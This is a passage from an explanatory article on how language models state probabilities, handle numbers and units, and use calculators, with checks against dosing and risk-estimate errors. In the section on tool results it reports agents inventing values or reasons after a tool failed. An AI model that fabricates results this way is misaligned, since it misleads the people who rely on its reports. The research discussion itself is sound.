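A model can also be badly calibrated and still rank its chances usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its estimates averaged 61.7 per cent, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10.3 per cent. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than it would have got by estimating 50 per cent every time. However, it solved three of the eight conjectures it had rated between 80 and 89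 per cent, and only two of the 42 it had rated between 50 and 59. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few successes, but someone could have used it to choose which problems to try first.

### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to give better ratings even though nobody knows the right rating for a single answer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to tokens. If q(i) is the token probability of rating i on a scale from 0 to 100, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

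sum over all ratings of q(i) × (y − i/100)²

A rating of 95 on a wrong answer contributes up to 0.90 to the penalty, while a rating of 5 contributes almost nothing. The researchers proved that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the rating closest to its true chance of being right. Training therefore requires only a record of which answers were correct.

They trained three small open models on one set of questions and tested them on that set and four others. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points.

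| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 28.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 43.9 | 18.8 |

The improvement carried over to most of the new subjects, but Qwen's ratings hardly improved on school mathematics, and its average error remained large. The method would also work against the finer estimates of Merdjanovska and colleagues, which average over several ratings, because a perfectly trained model would put all its probability on one rating.

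An easier option is to leave the model unchanged and correct its ratings afterwards. If answers rated 95 are right 80 per cent of the time, a program can replace 95 with 80. Ma and colleagues found that 50 marked examples were often enough to fit such a correction, but a correction fitted to one model and subject often worked poorly on others.

Training can also improve forecasts of outside events. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training improved the Brier scores of models with 8 billion parameters from about 0.25, no better than always predicting 50 per cent, to between 0.16 and 0.21.

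### Do the probabilities add up?

Calibration can't be tested until outcomes are known, but some errors can be found right away. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities missed this total by 0.122, and probabilities taken from its first answer token missed it by 0.293. Jev, a model that returns probabilities directly instead of writing them as text, missed it by 0.064. Jev's error was larger for three mutually exclusive possibilities, whose probabilities added up to 1.14.

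*OptimismBench* (2026) uses the same idea to look for bias, asking models separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. Training base models to be assistants reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models tested, but increased optimism in all four pairs of Llama models.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied a stricter test. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and it can be constructed against a forecaster only if the forecaster's probabilities contradict one another. The researchers showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the chance that the next return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session.

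In one case, a model gave a 40.00 per cent chance to a stock's return being slightly below zero and 38.33 per cent to it being slightly above. It then gave 81.67 per cent to the two ranges combined, which should have been 78.33. At those prices, a gambler could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents and sell the combined bet for 81.67. The payouts cancel, so the gambler keeps 3.34 cents whatever the stock does, or 1.11 cents per bet.

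The guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest change that would make the probabilities consistent, measured by the largest shift in any single probability. On average, this was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the 15 models, and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2, the worst. All 15 had Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, so models with similar accuracy can differ a hundredfold in coherence. Coherent probabilities can also be inaccurate. For example, a forecaster could be certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent without being inconsistent.

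GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95 per cent of the time, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. The contradictions nearly disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, although this doesn't show that the answers became more accurate.

### Irrelevant numbers

Andrews and Sarkar also added remarks that should not affect a forecast. "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities less coherent. A remark from someone who admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%" had one of the largest effects.

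Psychologists call the pull of an irrelevant number on people's judgment anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found it to varying degrees in six open models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) measured it with 100 factual questions, each with nine numerical options. Each question came after a sentence about a slot machine that contained a low number, a high number or, for comparison, a row of Xs. The average answer moved towards the number in all four models tested. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it moved by 14 per cent of the range of options for low numbers and 20 per cent for high ones, while in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B it moved by about 4 per cent either way. For one question, whose options ran from 15 to 49 days, a shift of 20 per cent would be about a week.

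The irrelevant number was always one of the nine options, so the models may partly have been picking a number they had just read, without changing their estimate.

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They ran each model on the prompt with the irrelevant number, but replaced the values at selected connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers with those from the prompt with Xs. Replacing the values at a small share of the connections removed most of the effect. Low and high numbers affected the models through largely the same connections, which were in middle and late layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama.

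This is good evidence that identifiable internal pathways produce anchoring in these models. It doesn't link anchoring to the magnitude or periodic codes described earlier, because the models answered with letters and the researchers didn't examine those codes. The irrelevant number might shift the model's position on an internal number line, but that is a conjecture.

Circles might also explain the preference for multiples of five. On a circle with period 5, the numbers 85, 90 and 95 fall at the same point, so a push towards that point would make all of them more likely. Dai and Wang measured only the token probabilities, which would look the same if the model had just learned that these numerals are common. Researchers could test the idea by altering the circles in the hidden state just before the model writes its rating.

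### When 0.4 per cent becomes 1 per cent

Suppose a machine has a 0.4 per cent chance of failing this year, and a failure would cost $5 million. The expected loss is

0.004 × $5,000,000 = $20,000

If a model rounds the probability up from 0.4 to 1 per cent, the expected loss rises from $20,000 to $50,000. A $30,000 safeguard that prevents the failure would then appear to pay for itself, although on average it doesn't. If the model instead rounds to the nearest whole percentage, the probability becomes zero and the risk disappears from the calculation. On a scale of whole percentages, ConfTuner's penalty would be lower on average for 0 than for 1, because 0 is closer to 0.4.

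The problem is worse for rarer events. If 10 million people take a drug, a side effect with a probability of 1 in 1,000 affects about 10,000 of them, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 affects about 100. A regulator might restrict a drug with the first risk and only add a warning to a drug with the second. Both probabilities round to 0 per cent, and confusing them worsens the expected Brier score by only about one millionth, so a good Brier score is no evidence that a model can tell them apart. An approximate sense of size should be enough to do so, since even a person limited by Weber's law can easily distinguish quantities that differ by a factor of 100. The difficulty is more likely to be in estimating the probability.

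Rare events in the real world provide few outcomes to test forecasts against, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used simulated worlds. The researchers ran a city-building game partway, gave 24 models a report on the city, and asked about later events such as disasters. They then replayed the game 1,000 times from that point to find the true probabilities. On 940 questions where the true probability was 5 per cent or less, the true probabilities averaged 1.5 per cent, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. More capable models were generally closer to the truth. In a strategy game, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13 to 34 per cent for events whose true probabilities averaged 2 per cent.

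These results don't necessarily contradict the 2025 finding that models are fairly well calibrated below 10 per cent, because the two studies sorted the questions differently. The 2025 study grouped events by the forecast, while Lee and colleagues selected them by their true probability. Suppose half of a set of events have a 1 per cent chance and the other half have a 19 per cent chance. A forecaster who can't tell them apart and gives 10 per cent to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but ten times too high on the rarer events. Some overestimation in the simulated worlds was therefore unavoidable for any forecaster with limited information. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could, and found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked.

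### How people treat small probabilities

People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, at least when they choose between gambles. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this with a formula for the weight w that a typical person gives to a probability p of winning:

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

| Probability | Weight in the decision |
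|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 91 per cent |

The first two rows are extrapolations, because Tversky and Kahneman tested probabilities between 1 and 99 per cent. If the formula holds at such low probabilities, a hundredfold difference in probability becomes a 16-fold difference in weight. The weights describe people's choices rather than their beliefs. Someone who overpays for a lottery ticket may know the odds exactly, so a weight of 5.5 per cent is a different kind of error from a model stating a probability of 5.5 per cent.

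People who bet money can judge probabilities very accurately. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined $273.6 million of bets on unlikely outcomes on the site Polymarket. Bettors paid an average of 1.17 cents for each dollar they could win, and the events happened 0.23 percentage points less often than those prices implied. That error is small in percentage points, but it cost the bettors about a fifth of their money. The study found the smallest errors at the lowest and highest prices, where theories of misjudged probability predict the largest. Market prices combine many people's judgments, so individual bettors may have been much less accurate.

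The way a risk is written affects people too. In denominator neglect, people focus on the number of cases and give too little weight to the total. Offered a prize for drawing a red bean, many people prefer a bowl with 7 red beans in 100 to one with 1 in 10. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed 1,286 people in 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 in 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Language models also handle some equivalent notations differently, so they could be tested in a similar way, by asking about the same risk written as 0.4 per cent, 1 in 250 and 40 in 10,000.

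### Measuring instead of asking

Researchers can measure how often a language model does something rare, such as giving a harmful reply. Simply collecting replies is inefficient, because if 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, a sample of 500 will contain none 95 per cent of the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead samples replies from an unsafe model that often gives harmful ones. It weights each reply by its probability in the model being tested relative to its probability in the unsafe model, so a harmful reply that is 1,000 times as probable in the unsafe model counts as a thousandth of a reply. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

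*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion by dividing the event into a series of more likely steps. For example, five steps that each have a 1 in 10 chance, given the previous steps, have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000. The paper also introduces scoring rules designed for such small numbers. Neither method can estimate the chance of a flood or a side effect, because researchers can't generate new samples of those events from a language model.

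### Models in place of expert panels

Risk assessments often need probabilities that nobody can measure. One standard way to get them is the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read a summary of the group's reasons and then revise. This can take months, so in *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each playing a different specialist.

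The first test used known quantities, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks. Estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for using the other agents' average success rate. Without the agents' names, the models' estimates had little or no value. The test is also weak evidence about very small probabilities, because it used overall success rates rather than rare events.

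Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts, this time with language models. One study asked for the chance that criminals with AI help would succeed in developing malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from a human panel's by an average of 5.0 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8, while a second human panel differed from the first by 16.6. The models differed more from the experts on long-term and open-ended quantities. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a middle estimate of about 65 mm, while the human experts gave 120 mm.

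The third study was Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Fritz is an author of both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Murray and colleagues built nine models of how AI could increase the damage from cyberattacks, each of which combines four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

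Nine security experts estimated the four factors for one scenario, and language models estimated them for all nine scenarios. The language models' probabilities were close to the experts', but their estimates of the other factors differed more and were often lower. The total risk is the product of the four factors, so if each is 20 per cent too low, the total is 59 per cent too low. For the scenario both groups assessed, the language models gave a lower total risk than the experts, with less uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

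When Lorenz and Fritz repeated this scenario, one large disagreement with the human estimates came from a misread quantity. The briefing gave a 30 per cent chance that a victim pays a ransom and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment once a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of these two figures, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would have been in the original run, because they made the change after seeing the disagreement.

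The models also understated their uncertainty. In the tests on hacking tasks, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. In Lee and colleagues' strategy game, ranges that should have contained about 90 per cent of outcomes contained 22 to 77 per cent. Discussion made the simulated experts look more certain than was justified. In the ransomware scenario, it reduced the average difference between specialists played by the same model from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but the difference between models only from 4.8 to 4.4. Agreement among copies of one model is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right, and comparing it with a second model's estimate is a better guide to how uncertain the estimate is.

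*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tests whether such estimates respond sensibly to new information, rising when attackers become more capable and falling when defences improve. A model whose estimates were all twice as high as they should be would still pass this test. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes an unresolved problem and notes that groups of human experts disagree with one another. The two malware panels differed by an average of 16.6 points, so a model could not match both.

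## Which checks catch which errors

A language model that never made an arithmetic mistake could still calculate the wrong dose for a child by treating a weight in pounds as kilograms. So whether a remedy helps depends on where the error occurs. Developers can change how a model represents and computes with numbers, though these changes are the furthest from practical use. Users can ask the model to write out its reasoning or give it a calculator, and ordinary software or a person can check the result.

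### Encodings that carry the value

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces every number in a text with the same token and multiplies that token's embedding by the number's value. The vector for 200 therefore points the same way as the vector for 2 but is 100 times as long. When the model writes a number, it produces this token, and a separate output supplies the value.

The xVal paper trained models based on GPT-2 from scratch on scientific data. In temperature forecasting, the xVal encoding's error was 18 per cent lower than that of the best of four text-based encodings, after nine hours of training instead of 19. In a separate comparison with three runs per encoding, the advantage was only about 5.5 per cent, which is within the spread of xVal's runs.

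xVal stores a number's value in the length of a vector, but a model's layers rescale vectors to a standard length, which interferes with that information. Developers therefore have to squeeze all values into a range from −5 to 5. If the largest value is a million, 1 and 2 become 0.000005 and 0.00001. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tried a logarithmic scale in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, but xVal still did poorly on all their tasks.

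Another option is to build in the circles that models learn by themselves. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives each number a single token with one circle per digit. For 4.17, the circles have periods of 10, 1 and 0.1, and their angles give the remainders 4.17, 0.17 and 0.07. A model with 38 million parameters learned to add six-digit decimals with 99 per cent accuracy from 6,400 examples, while models with ordinary tokens needed 409,600. The method also reached 100 per cent accuracy on more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication.

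Kreitner and colleagues found that the same encoding learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division. A model adding on circles only has to add angles. Multiplication has no such shortcut, so the model has to recover the digits, multiply them and convert the result back into angles. The two findings are compatible, because Zhou and colleagues multiplied whole numbers of up to four digits, while Kreitner and colleagues used numbers with up to 15 significant digits.

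BitTokens encodes a number as the 64 binary digits that ordinary computers use to store it. Small models trained with this encoding were nearly perfect at comparing, adding, multiplying and dividing. They were worse at averages than models with single-digit tokens, which can work out an answer one digit at a time. An encoding based purely on value also treats 1.1 and 1.10 as the same number, which is right for doses but wrong for software versions. It leaves the unit in a separate token, so the model still has to combine the number with its unit.

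Dutulescu and colleagues kept each number's ordinary digits and put an extra token in front of them, with an embedding computed from the number's value. When the model writes a number, it must first predict this embedding. In a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on arithmetic, the share of exact answers rose from 68.7 to 72.4 per cent. Division improved most, from 46.4 to 64.6 per cent, while addition gained only 2 points and accuracy on remainders fell slightly. The researchers describe the work as a prototype.

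### A built-in calculator and tidier circles

Dietz and Klakow added their calculator module after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At the end of the user's question, the module reads the digits and the operation from the hidden states, computes the result exactly and feeds it into the positions where the model writes its answer. Adjustable gates let the model bypass the module when a question involves no arithmetic.

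On a standard test with numbers of up to five digits, the model with the calculator got 98 to 99 per cent right for each of the four operations. A version with the same number of added parameters but no calculator got 22 per cent of multiplications right. The calculator handles one calculation per question, up to a length fixed in advance, and Dietz and Klakow didn't test it on word problems. It would multiply 41 by 20 correctly whether the 41 stood for pounds or kilograms, so it wouldn't catch a mistake in the units.

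Researchers can also train the internal geometry directly. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model answered 36.3 per cent of them correctly. They then trained a small set of added weights, penalising the model whenever its hidden states at layer 18 deviated from ideal positions on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. The penalty did not use the model's answers, but accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for ordinary training on the correct months.

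The untidy circles seem to have caused few of the errors. Copying only the tidied circles into the original model raised accuracy by just one percentage point, while copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. The training must therefore also have changed something outside the circles. In a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width, training on geometry reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while training on answers reduced it to 4.6. The method requires researchers to know the relevant internal code beforehand, and they have tried it on only these two tasks in one model.

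Most such changes still leave long numbers difficult. Ni describes one method that marks each digit's place within its number and lets a model trained on 20-digit arithmetic work with 100 digits. But *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) examined six published methods for extending addition to longer numbers and found that accuracy still collapsed at some length beyond those in training.

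None of these papers reports a deployed chat assistant that uses its method. One reason is that converting an existing model to xVal would cost about as much as training it did, Ni estimates. The calculator module and the geometry training can be added to a finished model, but giving that model an ordinary calculator is easier.

### What reasoning and calculators leave

Written reasoning corrects many procedural errors, such as dropped carries, but it can take many tokens. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight leading models from 2025 and found them almost perfect at comparing and sorting numbers. On multiplication and division, models with little or no reasoning typically made an error within the first 60 per cent of the significant digits. Reasoning models did better, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation.

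A calculator gives an exact result with far less text, provided that the model calls it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared models' calculator calls with whether each model could solve the problem unaided. Depending on the model, it made an unnecessary call or failed to make a needed one in 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic questions. Many of these mismatches were harmless unnecessary calls, which made up 38.2 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B.

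Missed tool calls matter more, and stronger models also make this mistake. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), GPT-5.5 skipped many calls that would have corrected its answers to word problems with large numbers. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) suggests that models may skip the calculator for small products and then get them wrong. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports the opposite mistake, with leading models calling a tool in 19.8 per cent of cases where no available tool was relevant.

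There is less direct evidence on how often models pass a calculator the wrong numbers. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long office-style tasks, found that most models succeeded less often when they made more faulty calls, such as to tools that didn't exist. Those calls fail visibly, but a calculation with a wrong number runs normally. In the medical study by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B took hundreds of wrong values from patients' notes even when it had both the formula and code.

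Training a model to use tools doesn't necessarily correct this. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* trained two small models partly on about 6,000 problems that call for a calculator. The reward depended on the reply's format, final answer and length, so the models got no separate feedback on whether they had chosen the right inputs.

Models can also mishandle a correct result:

- They may not find it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran chemistry simulations and either received the report directly or had to look up the relevant lines. They computed the right value about as often in both cases, but answered with it less often when they had to look it up.
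- They may reject it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that in at least 15 per cent of wrong answers, for every model and dataset tested, the tool had been right and the model had kept its own result.
- They may invent it. When a tool failed, the agents in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) stated a value they didn't have, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 per cent of cases. This happened mostly when nothing in the tool's reply marked it as a failure.

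Models also accept wrong results from tools, so telling them to trust their tools more would not solve the problem. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested models on several tools with corrupted output. When the false result had the right sign, models adopted it in 20.5 per cent of additions and 64.4 per cent of multiplications, perhaps because they can check a sum more easily than a product.

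Software can prevent some of these failures by clearly marking every failed call and copying results directly into the answer. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, recommends that a system report a number only if it can trace the number to a verified tool output, and otherwise state that the calculation failed. That rule would catch an invented or miscopied number, but not a correct calculation from the wrong data.

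### The right sum on the wrong weight

The child in the earlier dosing example weighs 41 lb, or 18.6 kg, and should receive 372 mg at 20 mg/kg. Suppose the child is five and the hospital's software accepts weights of 12 to 30 kg at that age. The table shows whether three simple checks would catch each error.

| Error | Dose | Repeat the calculation | Maximum of 2,000 mg | Weight range for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
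| Decimal point misplaced in the result | 3,720 mg | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Pounds treated as kilograms | 820 mg | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Last year's weight, 34 lb | 308 mg | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| 18 mg/kg instead of 20 | 335 mg | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The software needs information from outside the calculation to catch the last two errors. It can display the weight with its date, so that a nurse notices an old measurement, and take the rule from the hospital's protocol instead of the model's memory. The software needs testing too, because a faulty calculator like MedCalc-Bench's for fentanyl would have repeated its error every time.

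### Asking again in other units

Users can often detect a conversion error without knowing the right answer. They can ask the same question in two units or notations, use ordinary software to convert both answers to one unit, and look for a difference too large to be rounding. Mistral Small 4, for example, gave the total length of 11 boards as 3630 metres. If asked for centimetres, it might have given the correct answer, 3630 centimetres. The two answers would differ by a factor of 100, so the user would know that at least one was wrong.

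Swapping the order of the quantities in a comparison also helps, since some small models choose the same position each time. The software has to recognise equivalent notations, or it will flag correct answers as errors.

Atta-Duncan's results suggest that such tests would find errors that a single question misses. If a model ignores the unit, it gives 820 mg for a child of 41 lb and 372 mg for the same child at 18.6 kg, so the test catches the error. But matching answers can still be wrong. If someone typed "41 kg" into the record by mistake, every version of the question leads to 820 mg. None of the studies cited here measured how many real dosing errors these tests would catch.

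### Ranges and cut-offs

A range check works only if the range is narrow compared with the error. Suppose that software accepts values from L to U and that an error multiplies the correct value by f. Even the smallest correct value, L, will leave the range if f × L is greater than U, so the check catches every such error when

U/L < f

At 20 mg/kg, patients weighing between 3 and 60 kg need between 60 and 1,200 mg. The upper limit is 20 times the lower one, so a tenfold error can stay within that range, as when a 5 kg baby is given 1,000 mg instead of 100. A range for each age can be much narrower. Checking the dose per kilogram also catches tenfold errors, but it misses a wrong weight if the software divides by the same weight used to calculate the dose. If a patient's weight is wrongly entered as 41 kg, for example, a dose of 820 mg still comes to exactly 20 mg/kg.

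Small errors near a cut-off need a different check, because no plausible range would exclude them. A system can send a case to a person whenever the model's reading falls within a certain factor k of the cut-off. With the same assumptions as in the earlier formula for cut-offs, where σ is the size of the model's random error on a logarithmic scale, setting

k = e^(2.33σ)

keeps the chance of a wrong decision that nobody reviews at or below 1 per cent for any true value. With a σ of 0.034, k is 1.08, so a person sees readings within about 8 per cent of the cut-off. With a σ of 0.26, k is 1.83, and a person would have to review everything from 55 to 183 per cent of the cut-off. The rule gives no protection against a wrong unit, which can move a reading far outside the review zone.

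### Rules that medicine made for people

Hospitals already use rules of this kind to guard against human errors. Since 2004, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has barred staff from writing doses with a trailing zero, because a reader who misses the point in "1.0 mg" sees 10 mg. For the same reason, staff must write 0.5 mg, not .5 mg. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, also recommends commas in large numbers. The case for these rules rests mainly on reports of misread prescriptions, not trials.

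Models are less likely than people to overlook a decimal point, since they often receive it as a separate token, but medicine's rules for writing doses still matter because people read the doses that models write. One of these rules bans trailing zeros, which conflicts with the trick of writing 5.9 as 5.90 to help models compare decimals. Software could add the zero for the calculation and remove it before anyone reads the dose.

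In an independent double check, a second person works out the dose without seeing the first person's answer. If each person misses 5 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.25 per cent. If the second person merely confirms the first answer, the share of errors missed can stay near 5 per cent. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in a children's hospital. Only about 1 per cent of the required double checks were independent. In the rest, the second nurse already knew what the first had found. Where hospital policy required a double check, these shared checks were no better than single checks at preventing errors.

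The same problem arises when a person reviews a model's answer, as it probably did in the British study of medication reviews. A reviewer should work out the dose before seeing the model's figure, at least for high-risk drugs. One remedy Ni lists is to ask the same model several times and take the most common answer. This removes errors that vary from one reply to the next, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time.

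### Matching errors to checks

Risk estimates are the hardest to check because there is often no calculation to repeat or unit to convert, and rare events provide too few outcomes for comparison. If a published rate exists, looking it up is safer than asking a model to judge. Consistency tests can miss large errors. For example, a model could estimate a risk of 1 in 100,000 as 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the event won't happen as 999 in 1,000. These estimates would pass a consistency test because they add up to 1.

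| Error | Check that detects it | What can remain undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit, missed carry or misaligned sum | Recalculation in ordinary software | Wrong inputs or formula |
| Misread notation | The same question in another notation | An original numeral that is ambiguous |
| Failed unit conversion | The same question in another unit | A wrong unit in the record |
| Invented or miscopied tool result | Comparison with the tool's own output | A correct result from the wrong calculation |
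| Wrong weight or laboratory value | Range for the patient's age, with the source and date shown | A wrong value that looks plausible |
| Wrong formula or limit | Lookup in an approved protocol | An error in the protocol, or an unusual patient |
| Small error near a cut-off | Review by a person | A large error that lands far from the cut-off |
| Correct numbers but bad advice | A clinician who decides before seeing the model's answer | Facts missing from the record |
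| Wrong probability of a common event | Comparison with past outcomes | An error in a single case |
| Wrong probability of a rare event | Consistency tests, and published rates where they exist | A consistent estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 |
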